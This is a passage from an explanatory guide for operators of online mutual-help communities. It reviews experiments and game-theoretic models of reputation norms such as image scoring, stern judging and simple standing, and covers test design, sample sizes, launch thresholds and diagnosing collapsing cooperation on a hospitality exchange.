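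Their records counted every refusal, so anyone who punished free riders by refusing to help them got a worse record, as under image scoring. Excusing justified refusals would remove that penalty if members accepted the exception.

### Whether people excuse justified refusals

The evidence on this point is mixed. In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) let people choose whether to look into the reasons for a refusal. Their 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Providers saw the requester's three latest decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also click on a decision to see the record of the person the requester had helped or refused. The click was free in six of these groups and cost 5 points in the other six, compared with 200 points for helping.

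Providers asked for the extra information in roughly a third of the decisions where they could. Refusals accounted for 62.5 percent of these requests when the information was free and 87.5 percent when it cost something. Providers usually helped when they learned that the person had refused someone selfish, and usually didn't when the person had refused someone generous.

Participants cared much less about whether past help had been deserved than about whether a refusal had been justified. Among those whose individual decisions clearly depended on second-order information, all but one responded to the reasons for a refusal, and only one responded to the reasons for helping. Most people seem willing to excuse a justified refusal, as simple standing does, but few want to condemn someone for helping a bad member, as stern judging requires. An operator who chooses stern judging will probably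 have to explain it to members.

The largest group of participants looked only at how often the requester had helped. Groups with access to the extra information did not cooperate significantly more than those without it. Helping rates were 60 percent when the extra information was free, 51 percent when it cost something and 48 percent when it was unavailable.

People may also ignore the reasons behind a decision even when they don't have to ask for them. In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) showed every provider the requester's last decision and what the other person in that exchange had done before. The 168 participants played in groups of 12 and never met the same person twice. Helping gave the requester 25 units and cost the provider either 5 or 10.

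| What the requester did last time | Helped, when the cost was 5 | Helped, when the cost was 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped someone who had helped | 86% | 82% |
| Helped someone who had refused | 85% | 69% |
| Refused someone who had helped | 47% | 47% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 49% | 40% |

People who had justifiably refused got no more help than those who had refused without a good reason. There were only 60 to 124 decisions about each type of refuser at each cost of helping, so the data can't rule out a true advantage for justified refusers of up to about 19 percentage points at the lower cost or 7 points at the higher one. Gaudeul and colleagues also reanalyzed the data of Bolton and colleagues and found only a slight advantage when help was expensive, 31 percent against 26 percent. Second-order information increased helping in that earlier experiment, but probably not because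 providers were excusing justified refusals.

The two results are consistent if a minority of people care about reasons. In the experiment by Swakman and colleagues, the participants who reacted to reasons were those who had chosen to look at them. When everyone sees the reasons, the indifferent majority dilutes the effect. In Gaudeul and colleagues' theory, a population can be stable when everyone helps people who have just helped but people differ over which refusers deserve help. More than three quarters of their participants used one of the four strategies that the theory allows, out of 16 possible.

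In all these experiments, participants had to interpret a requester's history for themselves. If the platform gives each requester a single label, members don't have to do this, which should suit people who rarely consider the reasons behind someone's actions.

### Personal experience and recent kindness

Members of a real community sometimes meet again, so they can judge a requester from their own experience as well as from reputation. In *Personal experience and reputation interact in human decisions to help reciprocally*, Molleman, van den Broek and Egas (2013) let 180 students pay a small fee to see how a requester had treated them, how the requester had treated others, or both. When the two records conflicted, providers usually followed their own experience. They helped in 41 of 59 cases where the requester had mostly helped them but mostly refused others, and in 24 of 53 cases where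 the requester had mostly refused them but mostly helped others.

When the researchers made the information about others less accurate by reversing one decision in six, participants relied more on their own experience. They often consulted their own experience even when it covered only two past decisions and the record of conduct towards others covered twenty.

Personal loyalty affects the choice of norm. Suppose Ben once drove Ana to hospital, and he now asks her for a bed although his label is bad. She will probably take him in, and under stern judging she would lose her good label for it. Where members often know one another, the more lenient norm of simple standing avoids punishing this loyalty.

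People also respond to how strangers have just treated them. Mujcic and Leibbrandt studied this in a busy shopping-centre car park in Brisbane. A researcher waited in a side lane to join the main lane, and the team recorded whether passing drivers gave way. Of 157 drivers, 14.6 percent did. When a second researcher had just let the driver out of another side lane, 32.1 percent of 159 drivers gave way. The effect was about as strong 100 metres after the kind act as it was 17 metres after it. Having passengers made no difference, which counts against concern for reputation as the explanation.

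This is upstream reciprocity, which van Apeldoorn and Schram did not find. The drivers had received a favour within the previous few minutes and could pass on the same favour at once, whereas the travellers had received theirs months or years before. In addition to labels, an operator can use this short-lived effect by showing members an open request just after someone has answered theirs.

### What happens after labels disappear

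Some research suggests that enforcement can crowd out goodwill. If people cooperate because a contract makes them, they may stop believing that they or others would cooperate without one. Kuwabara (2015), in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, tested whether ratings have the same effect. In an online game, 101 students decided how many hours of work, from 0 to 10, to buy from agents who might deliver poor quality. For eight rounds, some students had contract protection, some saw ratings, some dealt with the same agent throughout, and some had no protection. All then played three rounds with strangers and no protection.

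Trust fell sharply in every group that lost its protection. Students who had used contracts then trusted less than those who had never had any protection, while students who had used ratings still bought about 1.6 hours more than the never-protected group. In a companion experiment with 83 students as agents, those who had worked under ratings also delivered better quality afterwards than agents who had never been rated. That advantage disappeared when Kuwabara used the unrated agents' first three rounds for the comparison instead of their last three.

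Ratings therefore don't seem to destroy goodwill, at least after a few days of use. But the agents the 101 students dealt with were computer programs that always delivered good work. In a real community, some members would start refusing once the labels were gone, and their refusals would wear down the remaining trust.

### Comparing providers who see labels with providers who don't

An operator can test a norm without inventing any profiles, because the platform controls what each provider sees. The most useful comparison is between two randomly assigned groups of providers, one that sees requesters' labels throughout the test and one that doesn't.

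Members with good labels may get more help partly because they write more considerate requests or have better photographs. In the group that can't see labels, the gap in help between these members and others comes from such factors. Subtracting that gap from the gap in the group that can see labels gives the effect of the labels.

A few rules keep the comparison fair:

- Each provider should stay in one group throughout. Kuwabara's results suggest that people who have used ratings behave differently for a while after losing them.
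- Providers who can't see labels can't know which refusals the norm excuses. The platform should leave their own labels unchanged after any request from a member with a bad label.
- On a hospitality exchange, both groups should see the requester's reviews as a guest. If hosts then still favour members with good labels, trust is a less likely explanation.

The test measures whether providers respond to labels. To find out whether members help to protect their own labels, the operator can tell a random group of providers that their decisions won't affect their labels for a month, then compare their acceptance rate with everyone else's. Engelmann and Fischbacher used a similar method when they hid some participants' records. The test should involve few members and end promptly, since requesters will go without help if the exempt providers stop giving it.

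### How many requests a test needs

For a simple comparison of two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of requests needed in each group is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The table starts from the 12.9 percent acceptance rate in the field experiment.

| Acceptance rates to tell apart | Requests in each group |
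|---|---|
| 12.9% and 28.1% | 107 |
| 12.9% and 20.5% | 374 |
| 12.9% and 16.7% | 1,367 |

With 96 and 93 requests in the two groups, van Apeldoorn and Schram had about a 75 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they found. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so an operator should plan for a difference perhaps half as large.

Comparing the gaps in two groups takes many more requests, because few members have a bad label when a norm is working. Suppose 7 percent of requests come from members with a bad label, as on the invented exchange. Suppose also that providers who see labels accept 28 percent of requests from members with a good label and 13 percent from those with a bad one, while the other providers accept 20 percent from both. The test then needs about 105 requests from members with a bad label in each group, or about 3,000 requests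 in total. If the gap is half as large, the test needs about 13,000.

These figures assume one request per provider. If each provider handles five, and each provider's decisions are slightly correlated (0.1), the operator needs 1.4 times as many requests. The exemption test needs a smaller sample. About 200 providers in each group are enough if exempt providers accept 10 percent of requests and the others accept 20 percent.

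A statistically significant response to labels can still be too small to sustain the norm. On the invented exchange, 3,000 requests might show with little doubt that hosts respond to labels by 15 points, but sustaining the norm requires a response of 79 points, or many hosts who would take guests in anyway.

A small site that can't collect thousands of requests can ask members how they would treat requesters with different histories. Gaudeul and colleagues did this in two of their rounds and paid participants according to their answers. Since each person judges every history, the sample can be small. If 20 percent of members would help only the requester whose refusal was justified and 10 percent would help only the one whose refusal was unjustified, about 230 members are enough to detect the difference.

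## Starting the norm and recognising when cooperation is failing

Under a sustainable norm, no member has a reason to refuse help as long as everyone else follows the norm. But when a site launches, nobody follows it yet. Refusing everyone is also sustainable, so members who start out refusing may continue to, even under a norm that would have kept them helping if they had started out helping.

Suppose a share f of members follow stern judging and the rest refuse everybody. A good label brings help only from the followers, so the gap in acceptance between good and bad labels is f. Helping is worthwhile only if f is at least the minimum gap calculated earlier, which is 23 percent in the example community and 79 percent in the invented hospitality exchange. With fewer followers, members who realise this stop helping, and the others then have even less reason to continue. With more followers,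 the refusers gain by joining them. Game theorists call this community bistable because it has two stable states, and the initial share of followers determines which one it reaches.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, find the same pattern in a population where successful strategies spread. Members who help only good requesters take over from constant refusers if their initial share exceeds

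c / [b × (1 − u_c)(1 − 2u_a)],

where u_c is the chance that an intended favour fails and u_a the chance of a wrong label. With a benefit of 10, a cost of 1 and both errors at 2 percent, the threshold is 10.6 percent. Their model has no discounting or turnover. With a label error of 20 percent, no failed favours and the weight of 0.72 on the next period, the formula gives 23 percent again.

They also describe how a group can leave the bad state on its own. If refusing to help depletes a resource that everyone depends on, such as a fish stock, helping eventually becomes worthwhile in itself and cooperation returns. A question-and-answer site can't count on this, because answering a stranger takes just as much effort when nobody else answers.

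### Getting past the threshold

An operator can lower the threshold, the number of followers the site needs, by starting with small favours. The threshold is proportional to a favour's effort divided by its benefit (c/b), so halving the effort halves the threshold if the benefit stays the same.

The operator can also bring the willing members together. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 members would follow the norm from the start. If the site opens to everyone on the first day, these followers make up 10 percent, too few for the norm to spread in the example community. If the operator instead starts with one section of 3,000 members, including all 1,000 followers, and keeps requests inside it, the followers make up a third and the others have a reason to join them. Once all 3,000 follow the norm, the operator can open the section to the whole site, where they will be 30 percent.

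### When old records decide the outcome

Even if every member follows the rule, the records they start with can affect how much they cooperate. Clark and colleagues show this for their tolerant trigger strategy, under which two partners cooperate only if each has fewer than K recorded defections. In their example, a fifth of members leave each period, and 2 percent of cooperative acts are recorded as defections.

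If K is 1, the share of members with good records settles at 25 percent wherever it starts. If K is 2, the share can hold steady at 98.6, 91.8 or 64.7 percent. It ends at the highest of these if all members start with clean records, and at the lowest if all start with bad ones. Members cooperate only when both partners have good records, so they cooperate in 97 percent of meetings at the highest share and 42 percent at the lowest.

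Bad records multiply because members get a mark even for defecting on a partner with a bad record, and only newcomers bring in clean records. Self-interest doesn't lead members out of the worst state either. If mutual cooperation earns 1, the gain from defecting on a cooperator is 0.4, and the loss from cooperating with a defector is 3.5, following the rule is each member's best choice in the worst state as well as in the cooperative one.

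According to the equations, a community in the best state recovers if a software fault gives bad records to a random 9 percent of its members, but at 10 percent it slides, very slowly at first, to the worst state. The operator can undo the damage by wiping everyone's record, because a clean start leads back to the best state.

Under stern judging, by contrast, labels recover from such a fault within one period. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) proves that reputations settle at a single level under each of five common norms, including image scoring, simple standing and stern judging, whether members share labels or judge privately. With these norms, an operator at launch needs to worry much more about how many members follow the norm than about the labels they start with.

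### Groups and the way back from collapse

Members also work in groups, for example to moderate a forum or run an event. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, study groups of three randomly chosen members. Each can put 1 into a pool, which is multiplied by R and split equally among the three. If R is 2, a contributor gets back only two thirds of their own contribution.

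Wei and colleagues searched all 262,144 combinations of an action rule and an assessment rule for groups of three. With error rates of 2 percent, 128 combinations stayed stable even at R = 1.1 and delivered more than 90 percent of the possible gain. All 128 follow a principle the researchers call "all good, help; one bad, halt". Members contribute if both of the others are good. A good member who finds exactly one bad member in the group contributes nothing and keeps the good label.

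When bad members are rare, someone who never contributes nearly always lands in a group with two good members. If those two contributed anyway, that person could benefit from the pool indefinitely. Withholding contributions prevents this, though it seems hard on the other good member, who also loses the benefit. Groups with two bad members hardly ever form, so the rule for them makes little difference.

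Twelve of the 128 combinations have a second resting point, where almost everyone is labelled bad. In these twelve, a member labelled bad can regain a good label only in a group with one or two good members, and such groups become rare once most labels are bad. The table applies the equations of Wei and colleagues to one of the twelve, in which a bad member recovers only by contributing alongside two good ones. In this example, observers wrongly give a bad label 5 percent of the time and wrongly give a good one once in 10,000 judgments.

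| Chance that an intended contribution fails | Good labels, if the community started healthy | Good labels, if it has already collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 73% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 55% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In this example, the healthy state survives until more than half of all intended contributions fail. Once it collapses, reducing failures to zero doesn't bring it back, and something else has to raise the share of good labels above about 5 percent. This is a strong form of hysteresis, where conditions have to improve well beyond the point of collapse before cooperation returns.

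The collapsed state disappears from the model's equations if just 1 percent of members leave each period and their replacements start with a good label. It remains if newcomers start with a bad label, as a guard against whitewashing. In the case that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, the collapsed state appeared only when members were wrongly labelled bad more than about 20 times as often as they were wrongly labelled good. They recommend second chances for members labelled bad and limits on false accusations.

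Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, to judge members' conduct in the three-person game. Both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, as image scoring does. Hints about successful norms made them harsher, but they still only occasionally excused a good member for withholding when one other member was bad. Newer models may judge differently, but an operator who wants a language model to judge conduct would do better to give it the assessment rule than to ask for its opinion.

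### Members who learn as they go

Members change their behaviour as they learn what benefits them. Zhang and van der Schaar (2011), in *Strategic Learning and Robust Protocol Design for Online Communities with Selfish Users*, model members who occasionally switch to whatever strategy would earn them most. Following the norm raises a member's label by one step, and breaking it resets the label to zero. They prove that this adaptation never leads members to serve more than the norm requires, so it cannot raise the community's average payoff.

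If errors are very rare, every member ends up at either the top label or zero. The whole community reaches the top label exactly when the weight on the next period's payoff exceeds c/b and the label that counts as good is low enough for punished members to recover soon.

The simulations had 1,000 members and four labels. With 5 percent of reports wrong, about 90 percent of members had the top label after 60 million periods and 10 percent had the label zero. With 20 percent wrong, the community never settled. Another run mixed patient members (a weight of 0.6) with impatient ones (0.3).

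| | Refuse everyone when among their own kind | Refuse everyone in the mixed community |
|---|---|---|
| Patient members | 28% | 34% |
| Impatient members | 82% | 60% |

Patient members make a good reputation label more valuable, which gives impatient members a reason to help. But impatient members also discourage some patient ones, so some regulars are likely to stop helping on a site that attracts many one-time visitors.

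These results describe the very long run. If each period lasted an hour, 60 million periods would take almost 7,000 years, so the starting point is a better guide to a site's first few years.

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether learners arrive at reputation-based cooperation on their own. Each of ten programs kept a running estimate of what helping and refusing earned, and usually chose the better one. A central authority assigned labels by stern judging. When a favour gave the recipient five times what it took from the giver, the programs cooperated hardly more than under a useless norm. At ten times, cooperation reached only about 40 percent. Models in which players copy successful others predict at least 70 percent at the lower ratio. Early on, the programs behaved too erratically for a good label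 to bring reliable help, so refusing seemed to earn more, and after that the labels had no effect.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. They prove that learners can sustain all of the leading eight norms if the weight on the future exceeds c/b and members can nearly always see each other's labels. This matches the earlier sustainability condition without report errors.

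For image scoring, Geng and colleagues find that the weight multiplied by the chance of seeing a label must exceed c/b. This result doesn't resolve the problem with image scoring, because their learners always refused bad requesters and so never faced the choice that undermines it.

Their learners started out refusing to help but still reached the cooperative state. Each learner updated its estimates from only 64 experiences at a time, so a lucky run sometimes made helping look worthwhile, and enough of these runs moved the whole population to cooperation. In a related game, the chance of this happening fell exponentially as the samples grew. The two studies also used different learning settings, so it is hard to say which difference determined the outcome. Both show that a stable norm can be hard to reach.

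Anastassacos and colleagues found that cooperation became stable when they both added programs that always followed the norm and rewarded each learner according to how well its strategy would do against itself. An operator can do something similar by recruiting volunteers who follow the norm from the first day, whatever the others do. In the example community, these volunteers would have to make up 23 percent of the launch group.

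The best starting label is less obvious when members must also work out what labels mean. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trained ten programs that developed their own reputation scores between −1 and 1. They cooperated 73 percent of the time when all scores started at 0, 56 percent when they started at −1, and 38 percent when they started at 1. The researchers suspect that scores starting at the maximum can only fall together, which makes good and bad members harder to tell apart. This matters less on a site with a fixed assessment rule, because the platform makes that distinction for its members.

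### Members who never adapt

Some members don't respond to incentives at all. A single member who always refuses to cooperate is enough to break a contagion strategy. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) shows that even a tiny share of members with fixed habits defeats another family of proposals, in which members are exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, as they are in Generous Scoring.

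Fixed habits destroy that balance because a past defection now predicts another one. The best response depends on the game. If members gain more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, they do best to defect against the partners most likely to cooperate. Someone who always defects then meets at least as much cooperation as anyone else and avoids the effort of cooperating, so cooperation disappears.

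If defecting pays more against a defector, as it did for the language partners, cooperation can survive. Each member sees a few of the partner's past actions, chosen at random. Heller and Mohlin prove that, when members see at least two, essentially one mix of strategies supports full cooperation:

- Everybody cooperates if the sample contains no defections.
- Everybody defects if it contains two or more.
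- If it contains exactly one, some members cooperate and others defect.

To sustain cooperation, some members must react to a single defection and others must not. If nobody reacted, members could defect now and then without consequences. If everybody reacted, each defection would lead to about two more when members see two actions, and cooperation would break down.

In their worked example, the gain from defecting on a cooperator is 1, the loss from cooperating with a defector is 3, and a small number of members cooperate or defect at random. Suppose Ana sees one defection in Ben's record. There is a one in three chance that Ben is one of the random members, who defect half the time, so he will defect on her with probability 1/6. If Ana defects, she gains 3 when Ben defects and 1 when he cooperates, which averages

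3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3.

On average, two future partners will see her defection. If a share q of members are strict, meaning that they respond to a single defection by defecting, each of these partners defects on her with probability q, which lowers her payoff by 4. Her expected loss is therefore 8q, which equals her gain from defecting when q is 1/6. The share of strict members moves back towards 1/6 because they earn more than other members when q is below 1/6 and less when it is above.

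Heller and Mohlin also compare what a site could show about members' past dealings. If members see only whether a dealing ended in conflict and not who caused it, cooperation survives only if the gain from defecting is less than half the loss it causes a cooperating partner. In the donation game, this means b must be greater than 2c. Showing how a member treated partners who cooperated, while hiding how they treated partners who defected, supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. It also protects members who justifiably refuse to cooperate with defectors, without the need for labels.

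A platform that computes one label for each member is less vulnerable to members with fixed habits. Under stern judging, members who always help weaken the threat exactly as much as the hosts who refuse everyone, because both treat good and bad requesters alike. Cooperation could survive with about a fifth of members of either kind in the hospitality exchange, and with 76 percent in the example community.

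### Finding the cause

A falling share of answered requests doesn't show why cooperation is failing, so an operator needs other figures too. The platform should log acceptances and refusals itself and keep this log separate from what requesters report. The table lists the most common problems.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Parameter to measure | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members with good records start refusing, especially demanding requests | Rising costs | Cost of a favour relative to its benefit, from a survey | Split large requests into smaller ones |
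| The share of bad labels falls, then help stops suddenly | Faster turnover | Share of members who leave each period | Improve reports to strengthen the threat |
| Bad labels and complaints increase, but providers accept as many good requesters as before | Noisier reports | Share of wrong reports, from a sample that staff check | Record refusals automatically and remind requesters to report |
| Members with bad labels vanish while new accounts ask for help at once | New-account churn | Price of a new identity, compared with what a good label is worth | Light dues for newcomers, or one account per person |
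| Members refuse people with good labels outside their own circle | Split opinions | How often two providers disagree about the same requester | Show everyone the same label and hide old reviews |
| The same accounts refuse every request | A stubborn minority | Share of members who ignore labels | Stop sending them requests |

Staff who check reports should look especially for refusals recorded as help. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) shows that, even if nothing else goes wrong, refusing to help bad members can't sustain cooperation unless the chance of detecting a refusal exceeds c/b, the ratio of the cost of helping to its benefit.

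If helping takes so much effort that making requests smaller isn't enough, the operator can add a penalty beyond refusal of help. Glynatsi and colleagues find that such penalties let cooperation survive at a lower ratio of benefit to cost, provided they don't burden the punisher too much. A short suspension imposed by the platform puts little burden on other members.

### A worked case

Over a year, the share of requests that hosts accept on the invented hospitality exchange fell from 93 to 73 percent, and the share of members with a bad label rose from 7 to 14 percent.

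Turnover is still 30 percent a year, and faster turnover would have reduced the share of bad labels anyway. If hosting had become too expensive for everyone, acceptances would have fallen almost to zero.

Noisier reports probably don't explain the bad labels. If everyone followed the norm, a 14 percent share of bad labels would mean that 20 percent of reports were wrong. But when staff contact a sample of guests, they find that 10 percent of reports are wrong, the same as before. Hosts would also still accept every guest with a good label, or 86 percent of all requests, and they actually accept 73 percent.

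The log shows that hosts accept 85 percent of guests with good labels, and nearly all the refusals come from the same 15 percent of accounts, which accept nobody. In the model, a minority of this size produces the same figures the operator sees, with 14 percent of labels bad and 73 percent of requests accepted.

The other hosts are still barely willing to take guests in. Refusing a guest saves a host 20 euros and now leads to a later loss of 0.85 × 25.2 = 21.4 euros, down from 25.2. If the share of members who accept nobody grew from 15 to 21 percent, the later loss would fall below 20 euros and the other hosts would stop taking guests in too. The operator should therefore now pause the accounts that accept nobody, both as hosts and as guests. Among the remaining members, the later loss returns to 25.2 euros and acceptances to 93 percent. Owners of small flats could keep their accounts active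 by doing an easier favour, such as showing guests around the city.

After a collapse, pausing these accounts would no longer be enough, because all hosts would be refusing and none would have a reason to start again unless 79 percent did so together. The operator would have to begin with something smaller, such as a single night on a sofa that costs the host 8 euros and saves the guest 40. The threshold for such stays is 8/(0.504 × 40), or about 40 percent. A relaunch in two cities whose residents often visit each other would exceed that threshold if half of the hosts there agreed in advance to take part.
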